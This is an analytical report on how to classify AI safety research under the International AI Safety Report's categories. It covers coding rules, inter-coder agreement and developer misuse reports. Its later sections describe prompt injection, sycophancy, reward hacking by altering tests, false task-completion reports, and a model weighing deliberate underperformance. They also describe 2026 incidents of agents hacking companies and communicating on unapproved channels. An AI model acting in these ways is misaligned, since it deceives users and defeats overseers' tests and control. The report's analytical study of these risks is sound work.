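In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a website or a database, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. In their section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues list this among the ways to attack AI systems themselves, along with corrupting the information that a system relies on. In their section on reliability, they describe it as a failure that an attacker induces, and one that is especially hard to prevent because the instructions arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

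Prompt injection doesn't fit completely into either malicious use or malfunctions. The attacker intends harm but may use only a line of hidden text and no AI. The victim is the system's user, who intends no harm, as in any malfunction, but the harm is not accidental. Prompt injection counts as a malfunction if the coding rule is based on the user's intent, and as malicious use if it is based on anyone's intent.

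Loss of control has a similar exception. Bengio and colleagues list it under malfunctions, but they also consider that someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI.

### Persuasion: one experiment, several causes

Research on persuasion usually measures how far people change their views after reading AI-written text or talking with a chatbot. The results can be relevant to all three categories. A fraudster may use the model to manipulate victims. A misaligned model may persuade people to drop their safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues include persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. Millions of people may also adopt a chatbot's opinions without anyone intending it. Their section on influence and manipulation concentrates on misuse, but Bengio and colleagues state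 that much of its evidence is relevant to the other risks too.

The International AI Safety Report cites one experiment under two categories. In it, 1,506 participants wrote about social media for around five minutes with suggestions from an AI system that favoured one side. Their own beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. The report uses the experiment under malicious use as evidence of AI's power to manipulate, and under systemic risks as evidence that people rely too much on automated advice.

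The table of persuasion experiments contains other hard cases. In a study with 2,190 participants, talking with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that lasted at least two months and that most people would welcome. In an industry-affiliated study with 108 participants, an AI system raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points in a realistic task involving long documents. That result is evidence about malicious use if a saboteur instructs the model, and about malfunctions if the model misleads its users unprompted. The measurement would be the same in both cases, so a coder has to look for the researchers' stated purpose.

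### A coding procedure

The following procedure uses the Report's definitions and settles most of these cases. The coder reads the title, abstract and introduction.

1. Write down the harm that the researchers want to reduce. If they mention none, or mention harms from different categories without making one of them the main subject, code the paper as cross-category work and stop.
2. Ask whether a person intends the harm. If so, code the paper as malicious use.
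3. If nobody intends it, ask whether the harm needs widespread deployment, meaning that it would largely disappear if only a few people used the system. If so, code the paper as systemic risk.
4. If a failure of the system is enough to cause the harm, code the paper as malfunctions. If the text does not give enough information to answer, code it as cross-category work.

The order of the steps matters. A mass disinformation campaign is intentional and also needs scale, so it would be classified as a systemic risk if the third step came before the second.

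Six invented papers illustrate the procedure.

| Paper | Harm | Does a person intend it? | Does it need widespread deployment? | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an agent to ignore instructions hidden on websites | A stranger hijacks the agent | Yes | Not asked | Malicious use |
| Testing how well a chatbot can talk victims into sending money | Fraud | Yes | Not asked | Malicious use |
| Reading a model's internal activity to catch concealed sabotage | The model acts against its developer | No | No | Malfunctions |
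| Measuring whether AI writing aids make a country's opinions more uniform | Loss of independent judgement | No | Yes | Systemic risk |
| Breaking a network's activity into readable concepts | None mentioned | Not asked | Not asked | Cross-category work |
| A filter for both criminal requests and accidental bad advice | Two, equally important | Differs | Not asked | Cross-category work |

The third step would code a paper on emotional dependence under malfunctions, because one lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot that hardly anyone else uses. The 2026 edition, however, puts emotional dependence under systemic risks. A coder who wants to stay close to the Report needs an exception for harms that exactly one of its sections covers, which would take that section's category. Emotional dependence also comes up under manipulation, so the exception needs a note that the section on human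 autonomy takes precedence.

Working from definitions also makes it possible to classify papers that fit no heading in the 2026 edition. Biased ratings of job applications count as a malfunction, and a chatbot's total electricity use counts as a systemic risk. These results are reasonable, but anyone publishing the tally should say that they come from the procedure and that the Report's writers chose to leave both subjects out.

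### Four ways to count ten papers

Suppose a developer publishes ten safety papers: three on malicious use, three on malfunctions, one on a systemic risk, and three on methods that address both malicious use and malfunctions. The totals for malicious use and malfunctions depend on how one counts the methods papers.

| Rule for the three methods papers | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risk | Cross-category | Total |
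|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign all three to malfunctions | 3 | 6 | 1 | None | 10 papers |
| Allow several labels | 6 | 6 | 1 | None | 13 labels |
| Split each paper equally | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | None | 10 papers |
| Use a separate code | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 papers |

Malfunctions are 60% of the total in the first row, 46% in the second, 45% in the third and 30% in the last. Delaney and colleagues in effect used the first rule by giving each paper its single best fit, and Strauss and colleagues also assigned one topic per paper. The method is simple, and the category counts add up to the number of papers. However, habitually resolving doubtful cases in favor of one category can make it look twice as large as another.

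Allowing several labels per paper keeps more information, but percentages can then be calculated out of either labels or papers. Malfunctions account for six of the 13 labels (46%) and appear on six of the ten papers (60%), and either percentage could honestly be reported. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, used a language model to label each passage from the companies' documents with one or more of 24 risks and supply a supporting quotation. A person then weighed all the evidence for each company. The risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from dozens of published classifications.

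Coders could also grade how fully a paper covers each category. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully each one covers each of the 24 risks. Such scores could separate a paper's main subject from a passing mention, but they would also give coders more to disagree about.

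Splitting papers between categories keeps the total at ten, but equal shares are arbitrary, since no one knows whether half of a filter's benefit comes from stopping criminals. The result also depends on how generously the coder assigns categories. If a coder decides that the three methods serve systemic risks too, as someone might argue for interpretability, splitting gives 4 papers to malicious use, 4 to malfunctions and 2 to systemic risks. The count for systemic risks doubles although the developer has published nothing new on them. If each paper instead counts in full under every label it receives, systemic risks rise from one label in 13 to four in 16.

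A separate code applies in the same way however many categories the methods serve, and it keeps doubtful papers out of all three. But it leaves almost a third of this developer's work out of the comparison, and the share could be much larger for a developer that publishes mainly on human feedback and interpretability.

Coders can record a paper's method and its risk separately from the start. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, categorised each paper by its method, the risks it addressed and the kinds of risk its method could reduce. With those records, anyone could later apply each of the four rules without rereading the papers.

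### Measuring whether two coders agree

A rule is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. The usual test has two coders sort the same papers independently. The simplest measure is the share of papers on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if both assigned categories at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

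kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

Take an invented example in which two coders sort 100 papers and agree on 70. One of them uses malicious use 30 times, malfunctions 60 times and systemic risk 10 times. The other uses them 25, 65 and 10 times. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two coders' shares for each category and add the results:

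(0.30 × 0.25) + (0.60 × 0.65) + (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.075 + 0.39 + 0.01 = 0.475

Random labelling in these proportions would produce agreement on 47.5 papers on average. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.475) ÷ (1 − 0.475), or about 0.43, which means the coders achieved about 43% of the possible improvement over chance. Most of the chance agreement comes from malfunctions, because both coders used that category often.

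A common convention treats values from 0.6 to 0.8 as substantial agreement and values above 0.8 as high. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one industry standard for strong agreement and adds that many texts argue for a minimum of 0.80. The invented coders meet neither standard, despite their 70% agreement.

Coders tend to agree more often by chance when they have fewer categories to choose from. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a study of AI research in software engineering, two people coded 88 papers. They agreed on 66% of papers when choosing among 22 research problems and 86% when choosing among three kinds of research posture. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.68. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 9% of papers with 22 codes and more than half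 with three. A tally using the Report's three categories is closer to the second case, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that its sorting rule works.

### Agreement in studies of AI safety and risk

Nobody seems to have published agreement figures for the Report's categories, but several studies have checked how consistently related material is classified. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three people judged whether papers from an archive of language-technology research concerned alignment and whether they had a social aspect, coding two successive sets of 50 items. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI models, some issued at release and others later, across seven categories of social impact. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance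 and allows for ordered scores and changing pairs of coders. For *Whose Safety?*, researchers checked their language model's sorting of conference papers against a second model's.

| Study | Question for the coders | Coders compared | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | Is the paper about alignment? | Three people, in pairs | Kappa 0.42 to 0.79, then 0.66 to 0.96 |
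| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | Does it have a social aspect? | Three people, in pairs | Kappa 0.44 to 0.76, then 0.59 to 0.92 |
| *Unmitigated?* | Does the passage acknowledge an AI risk? | People with people | Kappa 0.43 to 0.72 |
| *Unmitigated?* | Does the passage acknowledge an AI risk? | Language model with people | Kappa 0.64 to 0.88 |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | How fully does the report cover each impact? | Volunteers, in pairs | Alpha 0.75 at release, 0.83 later |
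| *Whose Safety?* | Does the paper pass a screening step on its motivation? | Two language models | Kappa 0.46 |

The first three rows suggest that people new to a rule will often disagree. Careful readers did so even on yes-or-no questions, which are simpler than choosing among three categories and a cross-category code. The pairs who judged alignment improved by 0.25 on average in the second round, so a tally should include a practice round before the real coding.

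In the screening step of *Whose Safety?*, the two models agreed on 85% of papers. Because 77% of the screened papers passed, the models would often have agreed by chance, which lowers kappa. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, gives 0.79 for the same data. A developer whose papers are nearly all about malfunctions would produce the same effect, so a tally should report both the raw agreement and the chance-corrected figure.

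Language models can match people at this kind of work. In *Unmitigated?*, the model agreed with the human coders more closely than the coders agreed with one another. This may not hold for new categories. When seven language models sorted laboratory tests by format, every pair reached a kappa above 0.9 on the larger of two data sets, but in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, three models with identical prompts averaged only 0.118. Two models can also make the same mistake, so a model's codes need checking against people's. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) did this by testing a language model against 300 reported harms sorted by hand.

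One study found disagreement over the boundary between misuse and malfunction, which a tally would need to draw. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), a language model sorted the entries in the MIT repository into the repository's seven broad categories, which include "malicious actors and misuse" and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The model matched the repository's coding 83% of the time. One mismatch concerned an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend, which the model classed as misuse and the repository as a system failure. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* concludes that such cases are not necessarily errors. The procedure above would not settle this case either, since an unintended purpose need not be harmful.

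### Is a rough count still useful?

All counts of research involve borderline cases, but there is a good argument that a rough tally is still worth having if its maker publishes the rule and keeps it fixed. The two invented coders disagreed on 30 papers out of 100, but most of their disagreements cancelled out. One coder's totals for the three categories were 30, 60 and 10, and the other's were 25, 65 and 10. A count can therefore be more consistent than the individual decisions behind it, and a fixed rule lets readers compare one year or one developer with another.

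A written rule also lets other people repeat the work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), people and language models coded the same texts from the same explicit instructions, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of coder directly. They had to write standard instructions for most of the studies they replicated because few published codebooks were available. Their main findings also held for three papers with more detailed codebooks.

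Disagreements between coders cancel out only when they go in both directions. If one coder assigns every methods paper to malfunctions and another assigns every one to malicious use, the difference grows with each paper. Coding more papers would not reduce it, because the coders are following different rules. Different definitions of safety work have the same effect. *Whose Safety?* compared its labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from overlapping conferences. The two studies agreed closely on ethics, but Roytburg and Miller had a broader safety category that included robustness and explainability. Including or excluding those two topics would add most of the cross-category work to a tally or remove it.

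Even under a fixed rule, researchers can describe their work in new ways, as Anthropic's interpretability team has begun to do. To check for this, a coder could record which harms the techniques in a sample of older methods papers could reduce, whatever the papers' introductions mention. If newer papers use the same techniques and only the stated purpose has changed, the apparent growth in work on malfunctions comes from a change in wording.

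An accurate summary of the ten invented papers would report three to six on malicious use, three to six on malfunctions, and one on systemic risk. A reader could conclude from these counts that the developer published least on systemic risk, provided that the methods papers don't serve that category, but couldn't tell whether it published more on malicious use or malfunctions.

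## What developer work falls under malicious use, and how much of it is visible?

To counter malicious use, developers test a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code. They train it to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that filter content. After release, investigators look for accounts that break the rules, ban them and sometimes publish their findings. A developer can also restrict a release to customers it has vetted. The mix of measures and the amount of work outsiders can see both vary across the Report's four kinds of malicious use.

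### Criminal content and influence operations

Work on fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is largely prevention and enforcement. Bengio and colleagues list filters that stop a model from producing such content, limits on who may use a generator, and the removal of sexual material from training data. They also discuss watermarks, which are machine-readable signatures that let others trace generated content. Watermarking helps against propaganda as well as fraud, so a paper on it fits malicious use as a whole better than any one of its subheadings.

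Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives an example of enforcement against an app studio that had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas it advertised as human. During two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with other AI developers whose models the studio had used, and gave Apple and Google information about the apps. The public record of this work is a few pages of that report.

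OpenAI publishes similar reports on covert influence campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, whose website carried copied academic work and an index favourable to Russia. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre's recruits apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that they wrote much of its published material themselves.

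OpenAI's website files the August post under "Global Affairs" and the October post under "Safety", although both cover the same kind of work. Anyone who collected only the safety posts would miss the August investigation.

Some developers also try to train models not to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues report mixed success, partly because developers must first define truth or manipulation. This research addresses unintended influence as much as propaganda, so much of it would be cross-category work.

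### Cyberattacks and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Enforcement can feed into research on cyberattacks. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its staff summarised each account's activity, published the analysis and used the findings to update the classifiers built into Claude. This work would appear as one item in a count of publications, and anyone counting staff would have to decide whether the people involved were researchers.

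The most prominent restricted release of 2026 also concerned cyberattacks. On 7 April, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model also wrote working attack code for such flaws without human guidance, for under $50 in some runs.

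The partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic later reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards.

Little of this would show up in a count of papers. A decision to withhold a model produces no paper, and Project Glasswing mainly produces repaired software. Anthropic published a system card and a risk report for Mythos Preview, as InfoQ (2026) notes. But a count that followed Strauss and colleagues would leave out the system card, and one that followed Delaney and colleagues would leave out the defensive work.

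### Biological and chemical risks

Testing plays a larger part here, because a developer needs to know whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025, including stronger filters on questions about weapons, because their tests could not rule out such help. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, with stricter protections than any earlier Claude model. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's own rules.

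The most informative tests are uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Researchers usually replace the dangerous task with a harmless one, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, and a tally that follows the Report's combined heading for the two would hide that difference.

### What the developers' safety frameworks cover

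A frontier safety framework is a document a developer publishes on how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

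Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four risk domains, usually from among cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues list the risks in the same twelve companies' frameworks, so readers can compare these risks with the Report's headings.

| Kind of malicious use in the Report | Frameworks that name it | Which companies |
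|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 1 of 12 | Cohere, for child sexual exploitation |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 of 12 | G42, Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Cyberattacks | 11 of 12 | All except Naver; Anthropic listed it as under assessment |
| Biological and chemical risks | 11 of 12 | All except Cohere |

The table sets a low bar, since it counts a framework that names only biological weapons. It also describes the versions in force in late 2025, and several companies have revised theirs since. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, too late for Stelling and colleagues to score the new one.

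Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on giving reasons for leaving a risk out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk, such as that it is plausible, measurable and severe, but did not explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere said it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on their likelihood was immature. None of the twelve described a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified.

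Companies sometimes work on risks that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI's framework does not list influence operations, yet the company has reported on them for two and a half years. Anthropic's framework omits fraud, but the company's investigators pursue it. The frameworks are about catastrophic harm, and a company can handle a romance scam under its ordinary usage rules. Listing a risk in a framework doesn't prove that the company works on it, either. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

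Frameworks are therefore a poor way to estimate how much work developers do on each kind of malicious use. An estimate based on them would put criminal content close to zero and give nearly all the weight to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Is this the easiest category to count?

There is a good case that it is. Whether a person intends the harm is usually plain from the first page of a paper on fraud or nerve agents. Teams sometimes carry the name of the threat, too: Anthropic (2025) credited an earlier threat report to a dedicated team called Threat Intelligence. A coder who sees that name on a job advertisement needs little further information. (The name doesn't always help. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is named after a method of testing.)

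The malicious use category works better for sorting developers' work than the four headings inside it. Anthropic's September report has seven chapters, and readers can roughly count the pages in the first six from the printed version's contents page.

| Chapter | Pages | Heading in the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 40 | Influence and manipulation |
| Cyber operations | 37 | Cyberattacks |
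| Surveillance | 30 | None |
| Conventional weapons | 18 | None |
| Biological misuse | 10 | Biological and chemical risks |
| Scams and fraud | 4 | AI-generated content and criminal activity |

Surveillance and conventional weapons take up 48 of these 139 pages, about a third. Both can count as malicious use, since someone who builds a system to track dissidents intends the harm, but neither has its own section in the Report. The last chapter covers illicit distillation, the covert use of one company's model to train another's. It belongs in a tally of malicious use only if a rival's commercial loss counts as harm.

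The number of pages on each kind of misuse is a poor guide to how common it is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Fraud gets four pages but may well take up a far larger share of Anthropic's investigators' time.

Intent is also harder to establish in a real investigation than in a paper's introduction. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher used Claude to collect and redesign venom toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could yield harmful compounds. Anthropic banned the account for using Claude from an unsupported region, so the ban doesn't show what the researcher intended. The company's classifiers had let most of the work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably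 identify intent in such technical work, and that developers should offer their strongest biology capabilities only to users they trust. A coder can still classify the report as malicious use based on its stated subject, but some of its cases may involve no malice.

Cyber evaluations are hard to sort because they are relevant to both malicious use and loss of control. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network helps to estimate what a criminal could do with the model, and what the model could do if it acted against its developer. Security measures can also address both risks. Stelling and colleagues define containment as protection against both the theft of a model and a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

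Developers' own labels don't settle how to classify cyber tests. Google DeepMind's framework lists cyber risk under misuse, separately from misalignment, so a coder who follows it would file every cyber test under malicious use. Under the procedure described earlier, a paper that gives misuse and misalignment equal weight as reasons for testing would be cross-category work. Which method the coder uses could move a large share of a company's testing from one category to another.

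### Work that stays out of sight

The concern about helping attackers applies to test results as well as to defences. Bengio and colleagues write that developers' biological and chemical evaluations are reported in varying detail or "withheld entirely". Researchers who publish a study of weapons assistance may also unintentionally break national security laws or international treaties. An outside count would miss any tests that were withheld, even if a company had spent months on them.

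Cyber findings are different because many can be published later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unrepaired, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company published technical details for only a subset. Describing a flaw is much less dangerous once the program's owner has repaired it, so a paper may appear a year after the work. There is no comparable repair for a pathogen recipe. A tally by year would therefore tend to count cyber work late and miss some biological work entirely.

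Much of the remaining work is invisible because it is routine. Developers seldom publish papers about retraining a classifier every few weeks or banning a thousand accounts. Public reporting also varies by company. In the risk assessment part of its July 2026 index, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, the Future of Life Institute gave C+ to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and failed Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Three of those four had not answered the institute's survey, so their grades may understate private testing, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

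### Which way each tally would err

A hypothetical developer illustrates the direction of the errors. It has twelve people working on malicious use, of whom eight investigate accounts and four test models and build classifiers. Together they publish two papers and one threat report in a year. Another twelve people study malfunctions and publish twelve papers in the same year.

| What the tally counts | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Share for malicious use |
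|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| All safety staff | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Research staff only | 4 | 12 | 25% |

Counting publications would understate developers' work on malicious use. Investigators write little for the public, and companies have the most reason to withhold the results that are most relevant to attackers. Including every short post about a banned network would raise the count, but the count would then depend on how often a company's press office posts.

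As a measure of research, a staff tally would probably err in the opposite direction and overstate malicious use. It would include investigators whose work resembles fraud prevention at a bank, and it would count all the work of teams named after threats as malicious use, even when their tests also address loss of control. In the invented case, leaving out the investigators cuts the malicious-use share from 50% to 25%. If two of the four testers spent half their time on loss of control, the share would fall only to 46%.

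If the count is meant to measure all safety work, the investigators belong in it. It is then less certain whether the count is too high or too low, because engineers who teach a model to refuse harmful requests may work on a general training team, and a search for jobs named after threats would miss them.

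## Where do reliability, bias and loss of control collide inside "malfunction"?

The malfunctions category is mixed because its harms share only that a system failed and nobody intended the result. It would hold studies of a chatbot that invents court cases, a model that marks down women's job applications, and an agent that turns off its own monitoring. The January 2025 edition had separate headings for reliability, bias and loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped the bias heading, and the two it kept are hard for a coder to tell apart.

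### How the Report separates reliability from loss of control

Bengio and colleagues judge reliability by what the developer or user intends, and most of their examples are everyday failures such as confident wrong answers and faulty code.

Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions, all of which would have to hold:

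- Capability: the system is able to undermine human control. The relevant abilities include planning and acting alone, deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising tests, and making copies of itself.
- Propensity: the system tends to use those abilities in harmful ways. Someone might direct it to do so, or it might be misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.
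- Deployment environment: people run the system where it has the opportunity to cause harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Bengio and colleagues write that loss-of-control scenarios differ from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems because they would require much greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways against oversight. The distinction therefore depends on how capable the system is and how bad the outcome would be, not on any difference in what researchers study.

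The definitions overlap too. An unreliable system fails to work as its developer or user intends, and a misaligned system tends to behave in ways that conflict with those intentions. One example of misalignment in the section on loss of control is an early version of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and hack a user. Bengio and colleagues call it misaligned in the sense that nobody intended such outputs. That sense also covers a chatbot that invents a court case.

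The two sections often describe the same subject from different sides.

| Subject | Example under reliability | Example under loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | A model misclassifies images when the lighting changes | An agent trained to collect a coin goes to the coin's old position after researchers move it |
| False statements | A model cites legal precedents that don't exist | A model disables a simulated oversight mechanism, then makes false statements about what it did |
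| Gap between tests and real use | Some failures appear only in real use | A model scores lower when told that a high score would restrict its deployment |
| Monitoring | Developers track how agents use tools and deal with other agents | Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misalignment |

The one real difference in the first row is that the image model has lost an ability, while the agent still moves competently but towards the wrong place. Researchers call the agent's failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system learns the wrong goal in training and pursues it with its skills intact. But a coder who reads only an abstract may see just that a model failed under new conditions.

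### Active and passive loss of control

A footnote in the section on loss of control limits the term to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems themselves act to undermine control. Bengio and colleagues contrast these with passive loss of control, in which widespread adoption weakens human control because people rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important social functions. They say the section on human autonomy partly covers similar scenarios. The report classes risks to human autonomy as systemic, so loss of control falls under two of the three categories.

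Suppose a developer publishes a paper on bank managers who stop questioning an AI system's advice on loans. The abstract could fairly describe this as a loss of control, so a search for that term could return the paper alongside one on sabotage by AI agents. The coding procedure set out earlier would place the paper under malfunctions if bad advice at one bank is enough to cause the harm, and under systemic risks if the harm arises only when much of the banking system depends on such advice.

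Developers' own headings can also mislead a coder. The "Systemic risk analysis" section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The heading apparently uses "systemic risk" in the sense of EU law. A coder who read it in the Report's sense would move OpenAI's work on loss of control, and some of its work on malicious use, into the Report's systemic risks category, which covers jobs and human autonomy.

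### Five behaviours that fit both headings

Hallucination looks like the clearest case of unreliability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI, gives results from two tests. When the 15 best models on one leaderboard summarised news articles, they introduced false information in 1.8% to 5.4% of cases. On AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law and health, 26 models had hallucination rates between 22% and 94%. The two sets of rates aren't comparable. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers but not refusals, so a model can do well by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer when it would probably be wrong.

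A paper that gives a model more facts improves its abilities, whereas a paper that trains it to admit doubt is closer to research on honesty. Bengio and colleagues list deception among the capabilities under loss of control and define it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They deliberately consider only what a system does and the effects, without assuming anything about what it experiences. Taken literally, their definition covers a chatbot that regularly gives users the same confident falsehood.

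Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively agreeable. The update was unreliable for users who wanted honest advice, and to researchers it also resembled goal misspecification, in which developers reward something that only approximates what they want. In their account of misalignment, Bengio and colleagues describe an experimental example in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

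Sycophancy is also relevant to human autonomy. Stanford HAI reports that INTIMA, a test of how models respond to people seeking companionship, includes undue agreement among the behaviours that reinforce a user's attachment. The same sycophantic model could therefore appear in papers on reliability, misalignment and emotional dependence.

Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing what the developers wanted. A coding agent might alter the tests so that its faulty program passes, and the customer then gets a defective product. Bengio and colleagues discuss the behaviour under loss of control because it can also cause safety tests to miss a dangerous ability before release.

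It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it found a shortcut by chance or has learned to look for one. An experiment could teach a model that its grader and its users want different things, then record whose wishes it follows. The result would be evidence about propensity, one of the three conditions for loss of control. But an abstract that mentioned only reward hacking could be describing an ordinary quality problem.

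Agents also report tasks as finished when they aren't. A test called Lazy Checklist gives a model unrealistic tasks and records whether it falsely marks them complete. An agent may do this because it has lost track of its progress, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a common weakness on long tasks. It may also be hiding a failure. The user receives the same false report either way, and a researcher can't tell which explanation is right without further investigation.

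Finally, some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one experiment, o3 answered questions about dangerous capabilities after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove that knowledge. Its written reasoning considered whether to do badly on purpose to be deployed. There is a strong case for classing this as loss of control, because a model that can hide an ability defeats the tests that developers rely on. But a paper can also present the same behaviour as a practical problem, that test scores don't predict how well a product works.

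### Agents that acted against their developers in 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. Researchers had seen models undermine oversight in rudimentary ways in the laboratory, agents failed on longer tasks, and models had copied themselves to new servers only when an experiment gave them the opportunity.

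Several incidents since then happened outside such experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board as they tried to do well on an internal safety test. They kept coordinating after they had found the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

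The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had left internal testing and hacked companies.

In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had filled a German wiki for software developers with posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the agents used the wiki to communicate with one another during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. Clark considered the episode less severe than the earlier one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode.

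These events make part of the 2026 edition's evidence out of date. Agents have worked together on an operation for days and have set up channels that their developers had not approved. The incidents still do not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, because the developers kept or regained control of their systems. That definition requires control to be nearly impossible to regain, so it excludes every incident that people manage to stop, even one that comes close to loss of control.

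That leaves a coder without a good heading for a paper about the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody instructed the agents to attack, so the paper belongs under malfunctions. The section on reliability covers failures among several agents, but in its documented example the agents failed to share resources because their interests conflicted, whereas the agents at OpenAI cooperated well. Bengio and colleagues also mention collusion there, as a concern for which evidence was limited. The incident could therefore count as a reliability failure because it involved several agents, or as loss of control because of what they did.

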